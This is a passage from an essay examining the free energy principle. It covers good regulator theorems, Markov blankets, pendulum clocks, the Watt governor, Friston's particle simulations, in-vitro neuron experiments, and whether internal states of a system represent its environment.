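The result also depends on strong assumptions. The controller must observe everything about the system it controls, bring that system to the target from any starting point, and then stop responding to it. Baltieri and colleagues note that a controller in noisy conditions has to keep responding, which violates the last assumption. These assumptions imply only that the controller models the combined system it belongs to. To conclude that it models its environment, control theorists also assume that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state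 of the combined system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify.

#### Beliefs from successful regulation

The 2025 good regulator theorem by Virgo and colleagues doesn't need these assumptions. It concerns deterministic systems that change in discrete steps and allows the agent to observe only part of its environment. An observer first chooses a set G of acceptable combinations of internal and external states. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the combined system never leaves once it has entered. The belief at internal state μ is then

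B(μ) = all external states η for which (η, μ) is in R

If the combined system is in R now, it will still be in R at the next step, so the next external state must belong to the belief at the next internal state. Beliefs defined this way therefore never exclude the true external state as long as the system stays in R. They may include external states that the evidence has ruled out, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

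For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The heater switches on when the temperature falls to 20 and off when it rises to 24. One possible R contains temperatures from 21 to 24 with the heater off and from 20 to 23 with it on. When the heater switches on, the signal implies that the room is at exactly 20 degrees, but the belief is only that it is between 20 and 23, because the heater's state doesn't record how long it has been on.

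Another set also satisfies the definition, with temperatures from 20 to 25 when the heater is off and from 19 to 24 when it is on. The thermostat then has broader beliefs, although its mechanism and goal are the same. Virgo and colleagues accept that this interpretation depends on the observer, who must choose the agent's boundary, its goal and the set R. They regard the resulting model as part of an optional stance towards the system, but one that depends on real patterns in the system's behaviour.

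The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief is always that the world is in one of the states in R. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, changing beliefs with each discovery. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the theorem gives no reason to build a regulator by first building a model, as Conant and Ashby recommended on the basis of their own theorem.

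If G contains all the states in which a system still exists, the theorem looks much like the free energy principle, since anything that can persist will then have beliefs about its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues see some similarity between σ and their own map from internal states to beliefs, but they don't know whether the two theories are related in a precise way. The theorem is more secure than the 2013 lemma but less informative, because its beliefs only specify which states are possible. A sensor that is only 80% reliable never rules out either state of the pond, so the counter and the latch would both believe that the pond is salty or fresh, and the difference between 0.94 and 0.8 would disappear.

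*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) extends the theorem to observers defined on hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. It likewise treats the internal model as an outside observer's interpretation rather than an intrinsic representation.

### Models that do not mirror the environment

Some writers on the free energy principle make the stronger claim that the brain's model comes to copy the structure of its environment, and they often cite the synchronization map in support. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) disputes this. Coalgebra is a branch of mathematics that compares systems by their observable behaviour, whatever their internal structure. The paper argues that because the environment is far more complex than the brain, the brain's model should be judged by whether it predicts the observations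 the environment produces.

The paper tries three precise definitions of Bayesian inference in a physical system. The strictest matches individual hidden states in the model and the environment, which must produce the same observations and change in corresponding ways, so the model would still have to reproduce much of the environment's structure. Another compares how Bayesian beliefs change but leaves out the observations, so nothing distinguishes one system from another and all count as equivalent. The paper's preferred definition compares probability distributions over hidden states. A distribution in the model matches one in the environment if both give the same probabilities for the next observation and continue to do so after any series of actions.

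This definition allows a model to be much simpler than the world, but it is too permissive to determine how a system should learn. Under it, the fixed pond and the redrawn pond are equivalent if both start with even odds, because the forecast for every future reading before any evidence arrives is 50% salty in both cases. Yet two successive readings agree 68% of the time for the fixed pond and only 50% of the time for the redrawn one. This difference does not affect equivalence because the definition carries the hidden distribution forward without updating it on the readings. A system that modelled a fixed pond as a redrawn one would count as having an equivalent model, although it would never learn from repeated readings.

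A stricter definition could also require the model to give the right probability to every sequence of readings. The main argument of *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* would still hold. A model that contains only a fair coin, with no pond and no sensor errors, gives the right probability to every sequence of readings from the redrawn pond. An observer can therefore interpret the latch as 80% confident about the pond's last state or as having an unchanging belief about a coin. Both interpretations are consistent and predict the readings equally well, so consistency and predictive success cannot establish that the latch has a belief about the pond.

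## What clocks, governors, simulations and neurons show

An observer who can choose the hidden states can find a consistent interpretation for almost any device, even a latch. To judge whether a real system infers anything, it therefore helps to ask what the inferential description adds to the physical one. Writers on the free energy principle have given inferential descriptions of two old machines, a computer simulation and dishes of living neurons.

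### Pendulum clocks on a beam

In the seventeenth century, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks on the same support gradually fell into a fixed rhythm with each other. As each pendulum swings, it moves the support very slightly, and this movement pushes the other pendulum. *Entrainment and motor emulation approaches to joint action* points out that this also explains why synchrony sometimes fails, such as when the clocks are on different walls or at right angles to each other. Huygens lacked the differential equations needed to predict how the rhythm develops.

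A standard simplified model now does this in one line. Let φ be the difference between the two clocks' positions in their cycles, measured from the alignment that the support favours. Let δ be the difference between their natural rates and K the strength of the coupling through the support. Then

dφ/dt = δ − K sin φ

If δ is smaller than K, φ settles at the value where sin φ = δ/K. When δ is half of K, for example, the clocks' phase difference stays 30 degrees from the favoured alignment, and anyone who sees one clock can work out where the other is. If δ is larger than K, the clocks never lock together.

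Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, use the clocks to examine Friston's 2013 argument but report no new measurements. They treat one clock as the internal states, the other as the external states and the beam between them as the Markov blanket. They argue that, on Friston's account, the first clock would then infer the state of the second and be a generative model of it, meaning a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what a system senses. As the clocks synchronize, the divergence between "belief" and posterior falls to zero. But the second clock infers the first in the same sense, and whether they synchronize depends on the whole arrangement, including how similar their periods are and how stiff the beam is. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the inferential description is possible but unnecessary, which they count in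 favour of an enactivist reading of the theory.

Their use of the beam as a blanket is doubtful, however. Their evidence is that the clocks don't synchronize if someone holds the beam fixed. This shows that the clocks influence each other through the beam, but a Markov blanket requires them to be independent given the state of a beam that is free to move. Huygens' pendulums settled into swinging in opposite directions, so their pulls on the support largely cancelled. If a free beam between two such clocks is at rest, one pendulum must be on the left whenever the other is on the right, so the clocks are strongly dependent given the beam's state. Knowing the beam's whole history doesn't remove the dependence, because if the beam has never moved, the pulls have always cancelled. The beam also has no separate sensory and active parts, since both clocks drive it directly.

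Each clock's state therefore predicts the other's very well, even though the beam between them is not a Markov blanket. Even with the inferential description, one still needs the physical quantities δ and K to tell whether a particular pair will synchronize. *Toward an Embodied, Embedded Predictive Processing Account* raises the related objection that a law covering both clocks and human cognition does not explain how either works.

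### The Watt governor

A Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue against the view that cognition is computation over internal representations. A computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed, calculate a correction and then adjust the valve. Watt's governor has no such steps and no symbols for the speed. Its arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and van Gelder held that differential equations explain this better than a program does. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) compares the governor's role in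 his argument to the Turing machine's role for those who regard the mind as a computer.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, took this standard example of a system without representations and described it as active inference, in which a system lowers free energy both by revising its estimates and by acting. They began with the usual equations for an engine close to steady running. If s is the angle of the arms, s₀ their angle at steady running and v the speed of the engine, then

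dv/dt = −c(s − s₀)

where c is a positive constant that depends on the machinery. They then wrote down a generative model of the engine "from the perspective of a governor":

s = h + noise

dh/dt = −α(h − s₀) + noise

Here h is a hidden state that supposedly produces the arm angle, and α is the rate at which it returns to s₀. Let μ be the governor's estimate of h, and let π_s and π_h be the precisions of the two noise terms. Near steady running, the free energy is, apart from a constant,

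F = ½[π_s(s − μ)² + π_h α²(μ − s₀)²]

The estimate μ changes so as to lower F, and so does the action a, which moves the arm angle towards the estimate:

da/dt = −k π_s(s − μ)

The constant k combines the rate of adjustment with the effect of the action on the arms.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg assume that α is very large. The estimate μ that minimizes F is a weighted average of the actual angle and s₀, and a large α puts nearly all the weight on s₀. If the two precisions are equal and α is 10, arms that swing out by 5 degrees shift the estimate by only 0.05 degrees. With μ practically equal to s₀, the equation for action becomes da/dt = −kπ_s(s − s₀), which has the same form as the equation for the engine's speed.

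The derivation works, but the belief it attributes to the governor is strange. Evidence hardly changes it, and since μ drops out of the final equation, no moving part of the governor has to represent it. The equation also depends only on the product of k and π_s, so a theorist could double π_s, the confidence assigned to the governor's reading of the arm angle, and halve k without changing the governor's behaviour. The expected angle s₀ depends on the engine's load as well as the governor. In the standard equations, the steady running speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the load, so a 21% heavier load slows the engine by about 9% and lowers the arms. The theorist then has to write a new s₀ into the model.

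Baltieri and colleagues similarly regard the generative model as an implicit description for an observer, not an internal representation that the governor uses. In a footnote, they add that one might just as well treat the engine as an agent that controls its observations of the governor, which is the same symmetry as in the clocks. They suggest that an asymmetry in how agents and environments interact could determine which is the agent, but leave the idea for later work. They also worry that virtually any system can be described as minimizing prediction error, which would limit what the description explains about cognition, though they still consider it a useful modelling tool.

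The governor's arm angle rises with the speed of the engine, and philosophers disagree about whether it therefore represents the speed. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes that the governor is a model of its environment from an observer's point of view but doesn't itself have a model. It also suggests testing the hypothesis that a system has a model by checking whether it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The governor has so far failed this test, because the active inference account of it recovers an equation that engineers already had.

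### Simulated particles

Clocks and governors have obvious parts, but Friston had to find the inside and outside of his simulated system before he could compare them. His 2013 simulation contained 128 particles. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states that followed the Lorenz equations, which can produce chaotic motion. Particles less than one unit apart affected each other's chemistry, and they attracted or repelled each other depending on their chemical states. Friston prevented a random third of the particles from affecting the chemistry of others.

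He ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds of simulated time and recorded in a matrix A which particles had been coupled during the last 256 seconds. From this he calculated

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

This matrix links each particle to those it influences, those that influence it, and those that influence the same targets. Friston took the eight most tightly interlinked particles as internal. The 38 other particles that the matrix linked to these eight formed the blanket, and the remaining 82 were external. The blanket's active particles lay inside a layer of sensory ones, an arrangement Friston compared to a cell with a cytoskeleton.

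He chose the number eight, and he notes that many blankets can divide the same system. He also found the blanket from the pattern of couplings and did not test whether inside and outside were statistically independent given the blanket's states. The analysis by Aguilera and colleagues shows that the pattern of couplings does not guarantee this independence.

#### Looking for the outside in the inside

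To see whether the internal particles carried information about the external ones, Friston summarized the internal chemistry over the last 512 seconds in 32 patterns. For each external particle, he then looked for the linear combination of these patterns that best predicted its motion. The best-predicted particle was the one furthest from the internal cluster, and the match was clearest during a large movement at about 300 seconds. Friston observes that the internal fluctuations seem to begin before this movement, as one would expect if they modelled it. But his patterns combine activity from up to 16 seconds before and after each moment, so a fluctuation that appears early may reflect internal activity that came later.

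A search through so many combinations will find a good match even in noise. If the slow fluctuations left the equivalent of 65 independent observations, 32 unrelated patterns would account for half of the variance on average. Friston guarded against this by repeating the analysis with the external motion reversed in time, which destroys any real link to the inside but preserves the motion's slow rhythms. In the original data, five of the 82 external particles scored higher than the best one in the reversed data. He gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052.

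That figure is too low. It is the binomial probability of six or more such particles, and the probability of five or more is 0.0034. The calculation also treats the threshold as fixed, although it is the largest of 82 scores from a single reversed analysis. If the true and reversed scores came from the same distribution, the five highest of all 164 would come from the true data about 3% of the time. Even the 3% figure assumes that the particles are independent, which they are not. The result is reasonable evidence of some dependence between inside and outside, but much weaker than it first appears. Many reversed or shifted versions of the data would give a better test.

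One would also expect dependence among particles that interact through their neighbours. Friston himself asks whether the internal states predict external events or cause them through action, and the correlation is consistent with both.

#### Fitting the map

The 2013 analysis did not estimate the synchronization map σ. In his 2019 monograph, Friston again used a synthetic soup of Lorenz systems to illustrate inference. This time he estimated the map with a fifth-order polynomial, a curve with six adjustable coefficients, fitted to the internal and external patterns that varied together most closely.

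Such a fit cannot show that σ exists. The cell with a two-layered membrane has no σ, yet a regression of the pond on the interior would still return −μ/4. Even in the original toy cell, a regression on the actual interior would not return σ, because σ relates averages.

The analysis also selects the patterns that covary most, so it shows only that some aspect of the internal activity goes with some aspect of the external motion. The theory claims more broadly that σ maps the whole average internal state to the whole average external state. Using the same data to select the patterns and judge the fit would make the relationship look stronger than it is. A stronger test would choose the patterns and fit the curve on one part of the simulation, then measure the error on another.

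Friston carried out an experiment on his particles that doesn't depend on finding patterns. He stopped the active, sensory or internal particles from influencing the chemistry of their neighbours and ran the simulation for another 512 seconds. The cluster lost its structure in each case, but kept it when left undisturbed. This is good evidence that the couplings hold the cluster together. It does not show that they do so through inference, since cutting the coupling between two clocks would destroy their synchrony too.

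### Cultured neurons

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew what there was to infer. For *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues grew cortical cells from rat embryos on dishes with 64 electrodes, using about half a million cells per dish. They stimulated each culture through 32 of the electrodes. The stimulation depended on two hidden sources, which a computer randomly set to on or off every second.

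Each electrode in one group of 16 followed source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability. For the other 16, the probabilities were reversed. When only source 1 was on, about 12 electrodes in the first group and 4 in the second gave a pulse. For an observer who knows these probabilities, a single pulse from the first group raises the probability that source 1 is on from 0.5 to 0.875. The cells received no feedback about the sources, so they could learn to separate them only from regularities in the pulses, a task engineers call blind source separation.

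A session consisted of 256 patterns, one per second, followed by 244 seconds of rest. Each culture went through 100 sessions, which took about 14 hours. Isomura and colleagues counted the spikes at each electrode between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each stimulus, because most directly triggered spikes occur earlier. The control condition had 30 experiments on 21 cultures. On average, about 17 electrodes per experiment recorded stronger responses to source 1, 15 to source 2, and between 11 and 12 to neither. The responses became more selective over the sessions. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of synaptic learning require, partly prevented this.

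#### From neural activity to a generative model

Isomura and colleagues represented each culture by two units, one for the neurons that preferred each source. The activity of a unit depends on the weighted sum of its inputs and on a firing threshold. By integrating the equation for this activity, they obtained a cost function that the activity minimizes. In earlier work they had shown that this cost function has the same form as the variational free energy of a particular generative model with hidden on-off sources. Each neural quantity then has a Bayesian counterpart:

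| Neural quantity | Bayesian counterpart |
|---|---|
| Activity of the two units | Belief about which sources are on |
| Strength of the synapses | Belief about how the sources mix |
| Firing threshold | Prior probability that a source is on |

Only the belief about the mixture benefits from memory. As with the redrawn pond, earlier states of the sources carry no information about their present state, but every pattern is evidence about how the sources drive the electrodes. A network that gradually becomes more selective therefore behaves more like the counter than the latch.

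In simulations, learning suffered if the prior probability was 0.2 or 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. Isomura and colleagues tested the model with drugs, lowering the excitability of seven cultures with diazepam and raising that of six others with bicuculline. Selectivity developed less in both groups, as the model predicted. This supports the link between thresholds and priors, but not strongly, because many theories of learning would also predict that neurons learn worst when they are far too quiet or far too active.

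#### Predicting sessions 11 to 100

The more demanding test used only the first 10 sessions to estimate the thresholds and initial synaptic strengths. The model then predicted the remaining 90 sessions from the stimuli alone, with synapses that changed to lower the same free energy. Isomura and colleagues report that the predicted and estimated synaptic strengths were strongly correlated, with an error below 4% up to the final session, and that the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in session 100.

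Isomura and colleagues calculated the synaptic strengths from the neurons' responses instead of measuring them, so the synaptic and response results are not independent. The synaptic error is relative to the total size of the strengths, on a scale where a unit that ignores an electrode already has a strength of 0.5. If the final responses were a third as selective as those of a perfect source detector, a forecast of no selectivity would have an error of only about 3.4%. The correlation is more informative, because a flat forecast would not correlate with anything. The response error is a mean squared difference between values from 0 to 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The main results compare the predictions with observations, but not with simple forecasts, such as that session 100 will look like session 10.

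The later sessions also influenced the test indirectly, because Isomura and colleagues sorted the electrodes by their average preference over all 100 sessions and then predicted the average response of each group. They excluded electrodes without a clear preference over the whole experiment. Every session also repeated the same 256 patterns, so the model predicted new responses to stimuli that earlier sessions had already used. As with Friston's particles, choosing the groups from the early data alone would be better.

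Some further results support the model. In four experiments the sources were unmixed, so each electrode followed only one of them, and in another four they were mixed equally, so they could not be separated. The model also predicted how these cultures developed, and free energy fell faster when the sources were unmixed. A model that only described how cultures typically age would give no reason to expect this difference.

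#### What a success of this kind supports

Isomura and colleagues accept that finding a Bayesian counterpart for every neural quantity does not validate the free energy principle, which can arguably describe any data. Their predictions depended on further assumptions, above all that activity and synaptic change minimize the same function. The cultures could have violated this assumption, and the researchers would then have had to give up this model of the neurons but not the general principle. The success of the predictions therefore supports the model far more than the principle.

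The neuron experiment also provides no direct support for the argument from Markov blankets. That argument assumes a steady state, but the statistics of these cultures changed for 14 hours as they learned. The neurons had no influence on the hidden sources, so the experiment did not include action on the outside world. The analysis linked neural activity to the sources through a specific model of how the sources produced the pulses, without identifying a blanket or estimating σ.

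The experiment meets the test of new predictions better than the governor does. The Bayesian description helped the researchers make predictions because it gave them a reason to derive activity and learning from one function, and to treat a change in excitability as a change in a prior. A physiologist could still have written the same cost function without calling it free energy, and would have predicted the same responses.

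The experiment belongs to a series by overlapping groups of researchers. In 2015 Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo reported in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* that such cultures learn to separate hidden sources. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, then compared the cultures' responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, but assumed the form of the generative model from the start. A later review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, describes the 2023 study as the most direct evidence yet for Bayesian inference in cultures. The three studies are not independent replications. In the 2023 study, only seven control samples and the samples treated with diazepam or bicuculline were new. The other recordings came from the 2015 experiments. Another laboratory could put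 the model to a stricter test by changing the mixture of sources halfway through training and predicting from the early sessions how the neurons will adjust.

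## Whether statistical mirroring is representation

Isomura and colleagues could predict how cultured neurons would learn without deciding whether the neurons' activity is *about* the hidden sources. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. A state with intentionality has representational content, meaning it presents the world as being a certain way and can be right or wrong. A footprint matches a foot, but it doesn't become wrong if the foot later swells. The synchronization map σ matches average internal states with average external ones, and several writers on the free energy principle argue that this match, or something built on it, gives internal states content.

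### The case for aboutness

In his 2019 monograph, Friston argues that a Markov blanket lets us interpret a system's internal states as representing its external states. He extends this to measurement in physics, where he takes measuring something to mean being in an internal state that maps to a probability density over external states. On this view, an observer can only hold beliefs about external states and never knows the states themselves.

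In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) distinguish two kinds of probability distribution. One is *of* internal states and describes how the system itself behaves. The other is *about* external states, and the internal states encode it.

Suppose someone prepares many copies of the toy cell, each with its interior at 3. At first the distribution of their interiors is a narrow spike at 3. It then drifts and spreads until it reaches the steady state, a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 0.75. This distribution covers only the cells' interiors, but each interior μ also has a variational density q over the saltiness of the pond.

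Each kind of distribution has its own measure of distance, called an information geometry. Friston, Wiese and Hobson call the geometry for the distribution of internal states intrinsic and the geometry for beliefs extrinsic. For beliefs, the measure comes from the KL divergence between neighbouring densities. In the toy model this is

KL[q_μ′ ‖ q_μ] = (μ′ − μ)²

The curvature of this function is 2, which is also the precision of q, so the distance between two beliefs is √2 times the distance between the corresponding internal states. If an internal state moves from −1 to 0, the belief moves a distance of about 1.4.

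This specifies precisely how far a belief has moved, but it can't establish that the cell has the belief, because the distance is calculated from q. If a theorist gave q a variance of 0.1, the same movement would cover a distance of about 3.2.

The contrast between a distribution "of" ponds and one "about" ponds is also less clear than it looks. When the cell's interior is at its average, q equals the posterior. At steady state the posterior is a long-run frequency, so it is a distribution *of* ponds, and it becomes a distribution *about* ponds when someone assigns it to the inside of the cell.

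Friston, Wiese and Hobson call their position a "modest representationalism" and explain in a footnote that one can describe such systems "as if" they represent probability distributions. They point out that one can also ascribe to a lectern the belief that the best way to persist is to do nothing, but this does not mean that the lectern has that belief. They accept that some systems only behave as if they computed with beliefs, while for others a computational description has real explanatory value. Calling a system representational is a stronger claim, because it requires ascribing content to the internal states.

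Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, try to get more out of the same mathematics. They start from the philosopher Frances Egan's deflationary theory. It explains a cognitive capacity by the mathematical function a mechanism computes, along with the algorithm, structures and processes that carry it out and the conditions in which the mechanism normally operates. On this theory, talk of what the structures represent in the world is an "intentional gloss", which helps scientists connect the mathematics with the capacity they want to explain.

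Ramstead and colleagues use the free energy principle to fill in this scheme. The function is variational free energy, the algorithm is descent on it, the structures are the internal states, and the process is active inference. The two information geometries replace the normal operating conditions. Ramstead and colleagues conclude that the mathematics already contains a semantics, and that aboutness is more than a gloss, because the extrinsic geometry links internal states to distributions over external states.

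Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy have developed a related defence, summarized in *The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023), which Kiefer co-authored. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the structure of the internal states as a whole to correspond to that of the external states as a whole, even if no single internal state stands for a single thing. KL divergence then measures how badly a system misrepresents the world, which would give the system a standard of correctness.

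### Covariation is cheap

The philosopher William Ramsey points out that many things respond selectively without representing anything. This is an objection to neuroscientists' common claim that a neuron represents whatever it selectively responds to. To explain the objection, Ramstead and colleagues note that skin darkens with exposure to the sun, but few people would say that a tan represents the weather.

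The objection matters because Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, among others, based theories of content on lawful covariation between internal states and things in the world. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that covariation alone amounts to content, and explaining where content comes from is now called the hard problem of content. By their standard, the toy cell seems to have no better claim to content than the skin does. Its σ is a ratio of two covariances, and the map works equally well in either direction between the cell and the pond.

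Ramstead and colleagues reply that any living system has an implicit semantics "baked into the system's dynamics". This semantics assigns each internal state a probability density over external states. But the objection is that such an assignment may reflect only covariation, so the reply comes close to assuming its conclusion.

Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues have a better reply. They say that internal states encode the parameters of a probability density, and that this density represents the outside world. On this view, internal states do not directly track external states in the way Dretske and Fodor had in mind. The difference affects the kind of content a state could have. Suppose that a cow usually causes a certain state in an observer's brain, but a horse sometimes causes it in poor light. Simple covariation does not easily explain why the state represents a cow and not "a cow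 or a horse". If the state encodes a density, it can assign a probability of 90% to the cow and 10% to the horse.

But a tan can also encode a probability density. A researcher who recorded skin tone and sunshine for a year could assign each shade a bell curve over the hours of sun in the previous week. The curve would be well calibrated, but the researcher would still be the one using it to infer the weather. Densities allow richer content than simple tracking does, but they don't explain why a state has content at all.

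### What the content would explain

Ramsey asks for the physical condition that makes something a representation at all. He argues that without such a condition, talk of content may be a philosophical gloss that adds nothing to the explanation.

Friston, Wiese and Hobson concede that anything one can say about the dynamics by treating internal states as representations, one can say equally well without doing so. Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues add that nobody can verify the description of internal states as updating a probabilistic representation, because an observer outside an intact blanket sees only the blanket. Biologists do open cells and record from neurons, but opening the toy cell would reveal a concentration of salt and its rate of change, and both would be the same whether or not the concentration represented anything.

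According to Ramstead and colleagues, optimal control theory assumes that the brain contains explicit instructions for each movement task, specifying how muscle fibres contract and stretch. They reject this hypothesis partly for lack of evidence. It can turn out to be false because it says the brain has a particular structure with a particular job. By contrast, once σ exists and a theorist has chosen a width for q, no further discovery about the cell could show that its interior fails to encode q.

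Egan's theory offers a solution, since it relies on the mathematical function for explanation. The function, however, does not determine what the computation is about. A device that adds one for each click computes the same function whether the clicks come from a salt sensor or from visitors passing through a turnstile. Ramstead and colleagues use the extrinsic geometry to connect the function with its surroundings. But the only part of this geometry that ties η to a real pond is the steady-state density, which records how often each state of the pond occurs with each state of the cell, so the explanation again depends on covariation.

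Content might still explain why a system succeeds. If someone uses a map to cross a city, she succeeds partly because the map is accurate. Internal states would have this kind of content only if the system's success depended on how well they matched the world.

### Whether the system uses the match

Philosophers such as Paweł Gładziejewski and Nicholas Shea have developed this idea into theories of structural representation. On these theories, a representation works like a map. The relations between its parts resemble the relations between the things it represents, and the system can exploit the resemblance. Ramstead and colleagues find this the most compelling kind of representationalism. They say that such a structure should be able to guide behaviour, should let the system detect errors, and should be available "offline", when the system is not in contact with what the structure represents.

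The toy cell has the resemblance, because a higher average saltiness inside the cell goes with a higher average saltiness in the pond. But σ exists whether or not anything uses the resemblance. Suppose the cell also contains a dye whose brightness responds at once to the tension of the membrane. At each tension, the brightness has the same average and spread as the interior's saltiness, and the dye affects nothing else in the cell. The pond, membrane and dye then have the same joint distribution as the pond, membrane and salt in the toy model, so the dye has the same σ and the same q. It therefore encodes the same "beliefs" about the pond, although the cell would behave exactly the same without it.

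The free energy principle offers a way to distinguish representation from mere statistical mirroring, because it is also a theory of action. Active states depend on internal states but not directly on external ones. Friston, Wiese and Hobson argue that a system will therefore look as if it acts on its beliefs about the outside. Ramstead and colleagues likewise hold that internal states encode information that guides adaptive behaviour. A dye or a tan would then not count as a representation, because neither guides behaviour.

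The effect of internal states on action is the most promising part of the case for representation, but it isn't enough. Suppose that a high concentration of salt in the cell switches on a pump that expels salt. The concentration guides action, but the pump's success doesn't depend on any match with the pond, because the pump only has to correct the concentration it responds to. Now suppose that a high concentration instead closes a pore, and that this helps the cell only if the pond is salty, so the success of the action does depend on the match.

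A biologist could distinguish the two cases by stretching and relaxing the membrane at random, so that the interior no longer varied with the pond. The pump would still correct the interior, but the pore would often close at the wrong time. So only the pore uses the interior as a stand-in for the pond, although a Markov blanket is compatible with either case.

In one of the simulations that Friston, Wiese and Hobson present, the agent clearly uses the probabilities it encodes. It looks at a picture of a face, seeing only a small part at a time, and has three hypotheses, that the face is upright, inverted or rotated. Before each of its eight eye movements, it uses its current beliefs to calculate where looking would be most informative. Its confidence in the correct hypothesis grows as it looks around, and it tends not to return to a place it has just looked at. If someone changed the encoded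 probabilities halfway through, the next eye movement could change too.

The simulated agent works this way because its designers wrote an algorithm that calculates with the probabilities. A brain might use a similar algorithm, and neuroscientists can look for one. But the boundary around the brain is no reason to expect one, since the idle dye also lies behind a boundary.

### What the state is about

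In the toy model, the interior correlates more strongly with the membrane's tension (about −0.58) than with the pond (0.33). If the interior represented whatever it covaried with most closely, it would represent the membrane. The theory excludes this by defining q as a density over external states.

The external states also include much more than saltiness. The pond becomes saltier as water evaporates, so the average number of days since the last rain also varies with the tension. If that average increases by two days for each unit of saltiness, an average interior of −1 corresponds both to a pond one unit fresher than normal and to rain two days more recent than normal. One could define q over either quantity or both. One could even include the brightness of a distant star, though q's "belief" about it would never change because the star is unrelated to the membrane. A theory of representation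 should explain why the cell's interior is about salt and not about rain or stars.

Ramstead and colleagues partly welcome this freedom. They suggest that internal states encode an "ontology", a set of categories that a creature uses to interpret what it senses, and that the external states in its model are "fictive" and need not correspond to anything that exists. Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues similarly say that the categories may vary arbitrarily as long as the average evidence for the model stays the same. They compare this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that our categories are like theoretical posits, which we keep because they help us predict experience.

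The idea that external states belong to a system's own ontology, and may be fictions, is attractive for human beings, who have believed in phlogiston and witches. But it is hard to reconcile with the construction of σ. The average pond, η̄(b), is calculated over real ponds, and q is centred on that average. If the external states are fictions, the interior has no such average to match, and the blanket gives no reason to attribute one fiction to the cell over another. If they are real, the statistics of the actual pond fix the content, and the cell has no ontology of its own.

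Considering how the cell uses its interior would narrow down what the interior stands for. Closing the pore protects the cell from salt, whether the salt comes from a lack of rain or from a spill. This is a good reason to say that the interior stands for saltiness rather than days without rain. But that reason depends on what the pore does for the cell, which the extrinsic geometry leaves out.

### Whether the system can be wrong

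Ramstead and colleagues call misrepresentation "an outstanding issue" for their account. They agree with critics that the theory's information measures capture only covariance, which cannot account for error, but they think this picture is incomplete. They also say that Bayesian beliefs lack truth conditions, but that alone does not rule out error, since a map isn't true or false in the way a sentence is and can still show a bridge in the wrong place.

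For the average interior, q equals the posterior by definition, as Friston acknowledges in his 2019 proof. This rules out one kind of mismatch, in which the average interior's belief fails to fit the evidence from the membrane.

A belief can fit the evidence and still be wrong about the world. The table compares four cases in the toy model, all with a tension of 2, so the posterior is centred on −1 in each. The third column gives the KL divergence of q from the posterior. The fourth gives −ln q(η), which is lower the more probability density the belief assigns to the actual pond.

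| Interior | Actual pond | Divergence from the posterior | −ln q(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 4.57 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 4.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.57 |

In the second row, the belief is the correct posterior but the evidence is misleading, because the pond is salty even though high tension usually goes with fresh water. A doctor is in the same position when she trusts a reliable test that happens to give the wrong result. In the last row, the interior has fluctuated far from its average and is accurate by luck.

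KL divergence therefore measures how well a belief fits the evidence, which is closer to rationality than to truth. Kiefer and Hohwy need it to measure accuracy, but it is zero in the second row, where the belief is badly wrong about the pond, and large in the last row, where the belief is accurate.

A defender could use the fourth column instead and say that the average interior misrepresents the pond in the second row. This reply is reasonable and gives the theory a real kind of inaccuracy, but only one kind. Over all the occasions when the tension is 2, the average interior's belief gives each level of saltiness a probability that exactly matches how often that level occurs. The belief can therefore be inaccurate on a particular day, but it can't be systematically wrong, as an animal's may be when it moves to a new habitat or a person's may be about her own health.

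#### Error or noise

The actual interior can depart from the posterior, as the last two rows show. Such a departure is an error only if the cell has a standard that the departure violates. The interior's tendency to return to −1 doesn't show that it is correcting an error. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom, and nobody thinks it was mistaken when it was halfway up the side. On theories of structural representation, the system should be able to detect its errors. Nothing in the toy cell compares its interior with the evidence and responds to the difference, except the push and pull that moves the interior anyway.

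Treating fluctuations as errors raises a further difficulty. The interior of a cell with no internal noise would never leave its average. If fluctuations were the only possible errors, this cell could not misrepresent anything, so according to the test it would represent nothing. Yet a thermometer still represents temperature after its maker removes a tremor from the needle.

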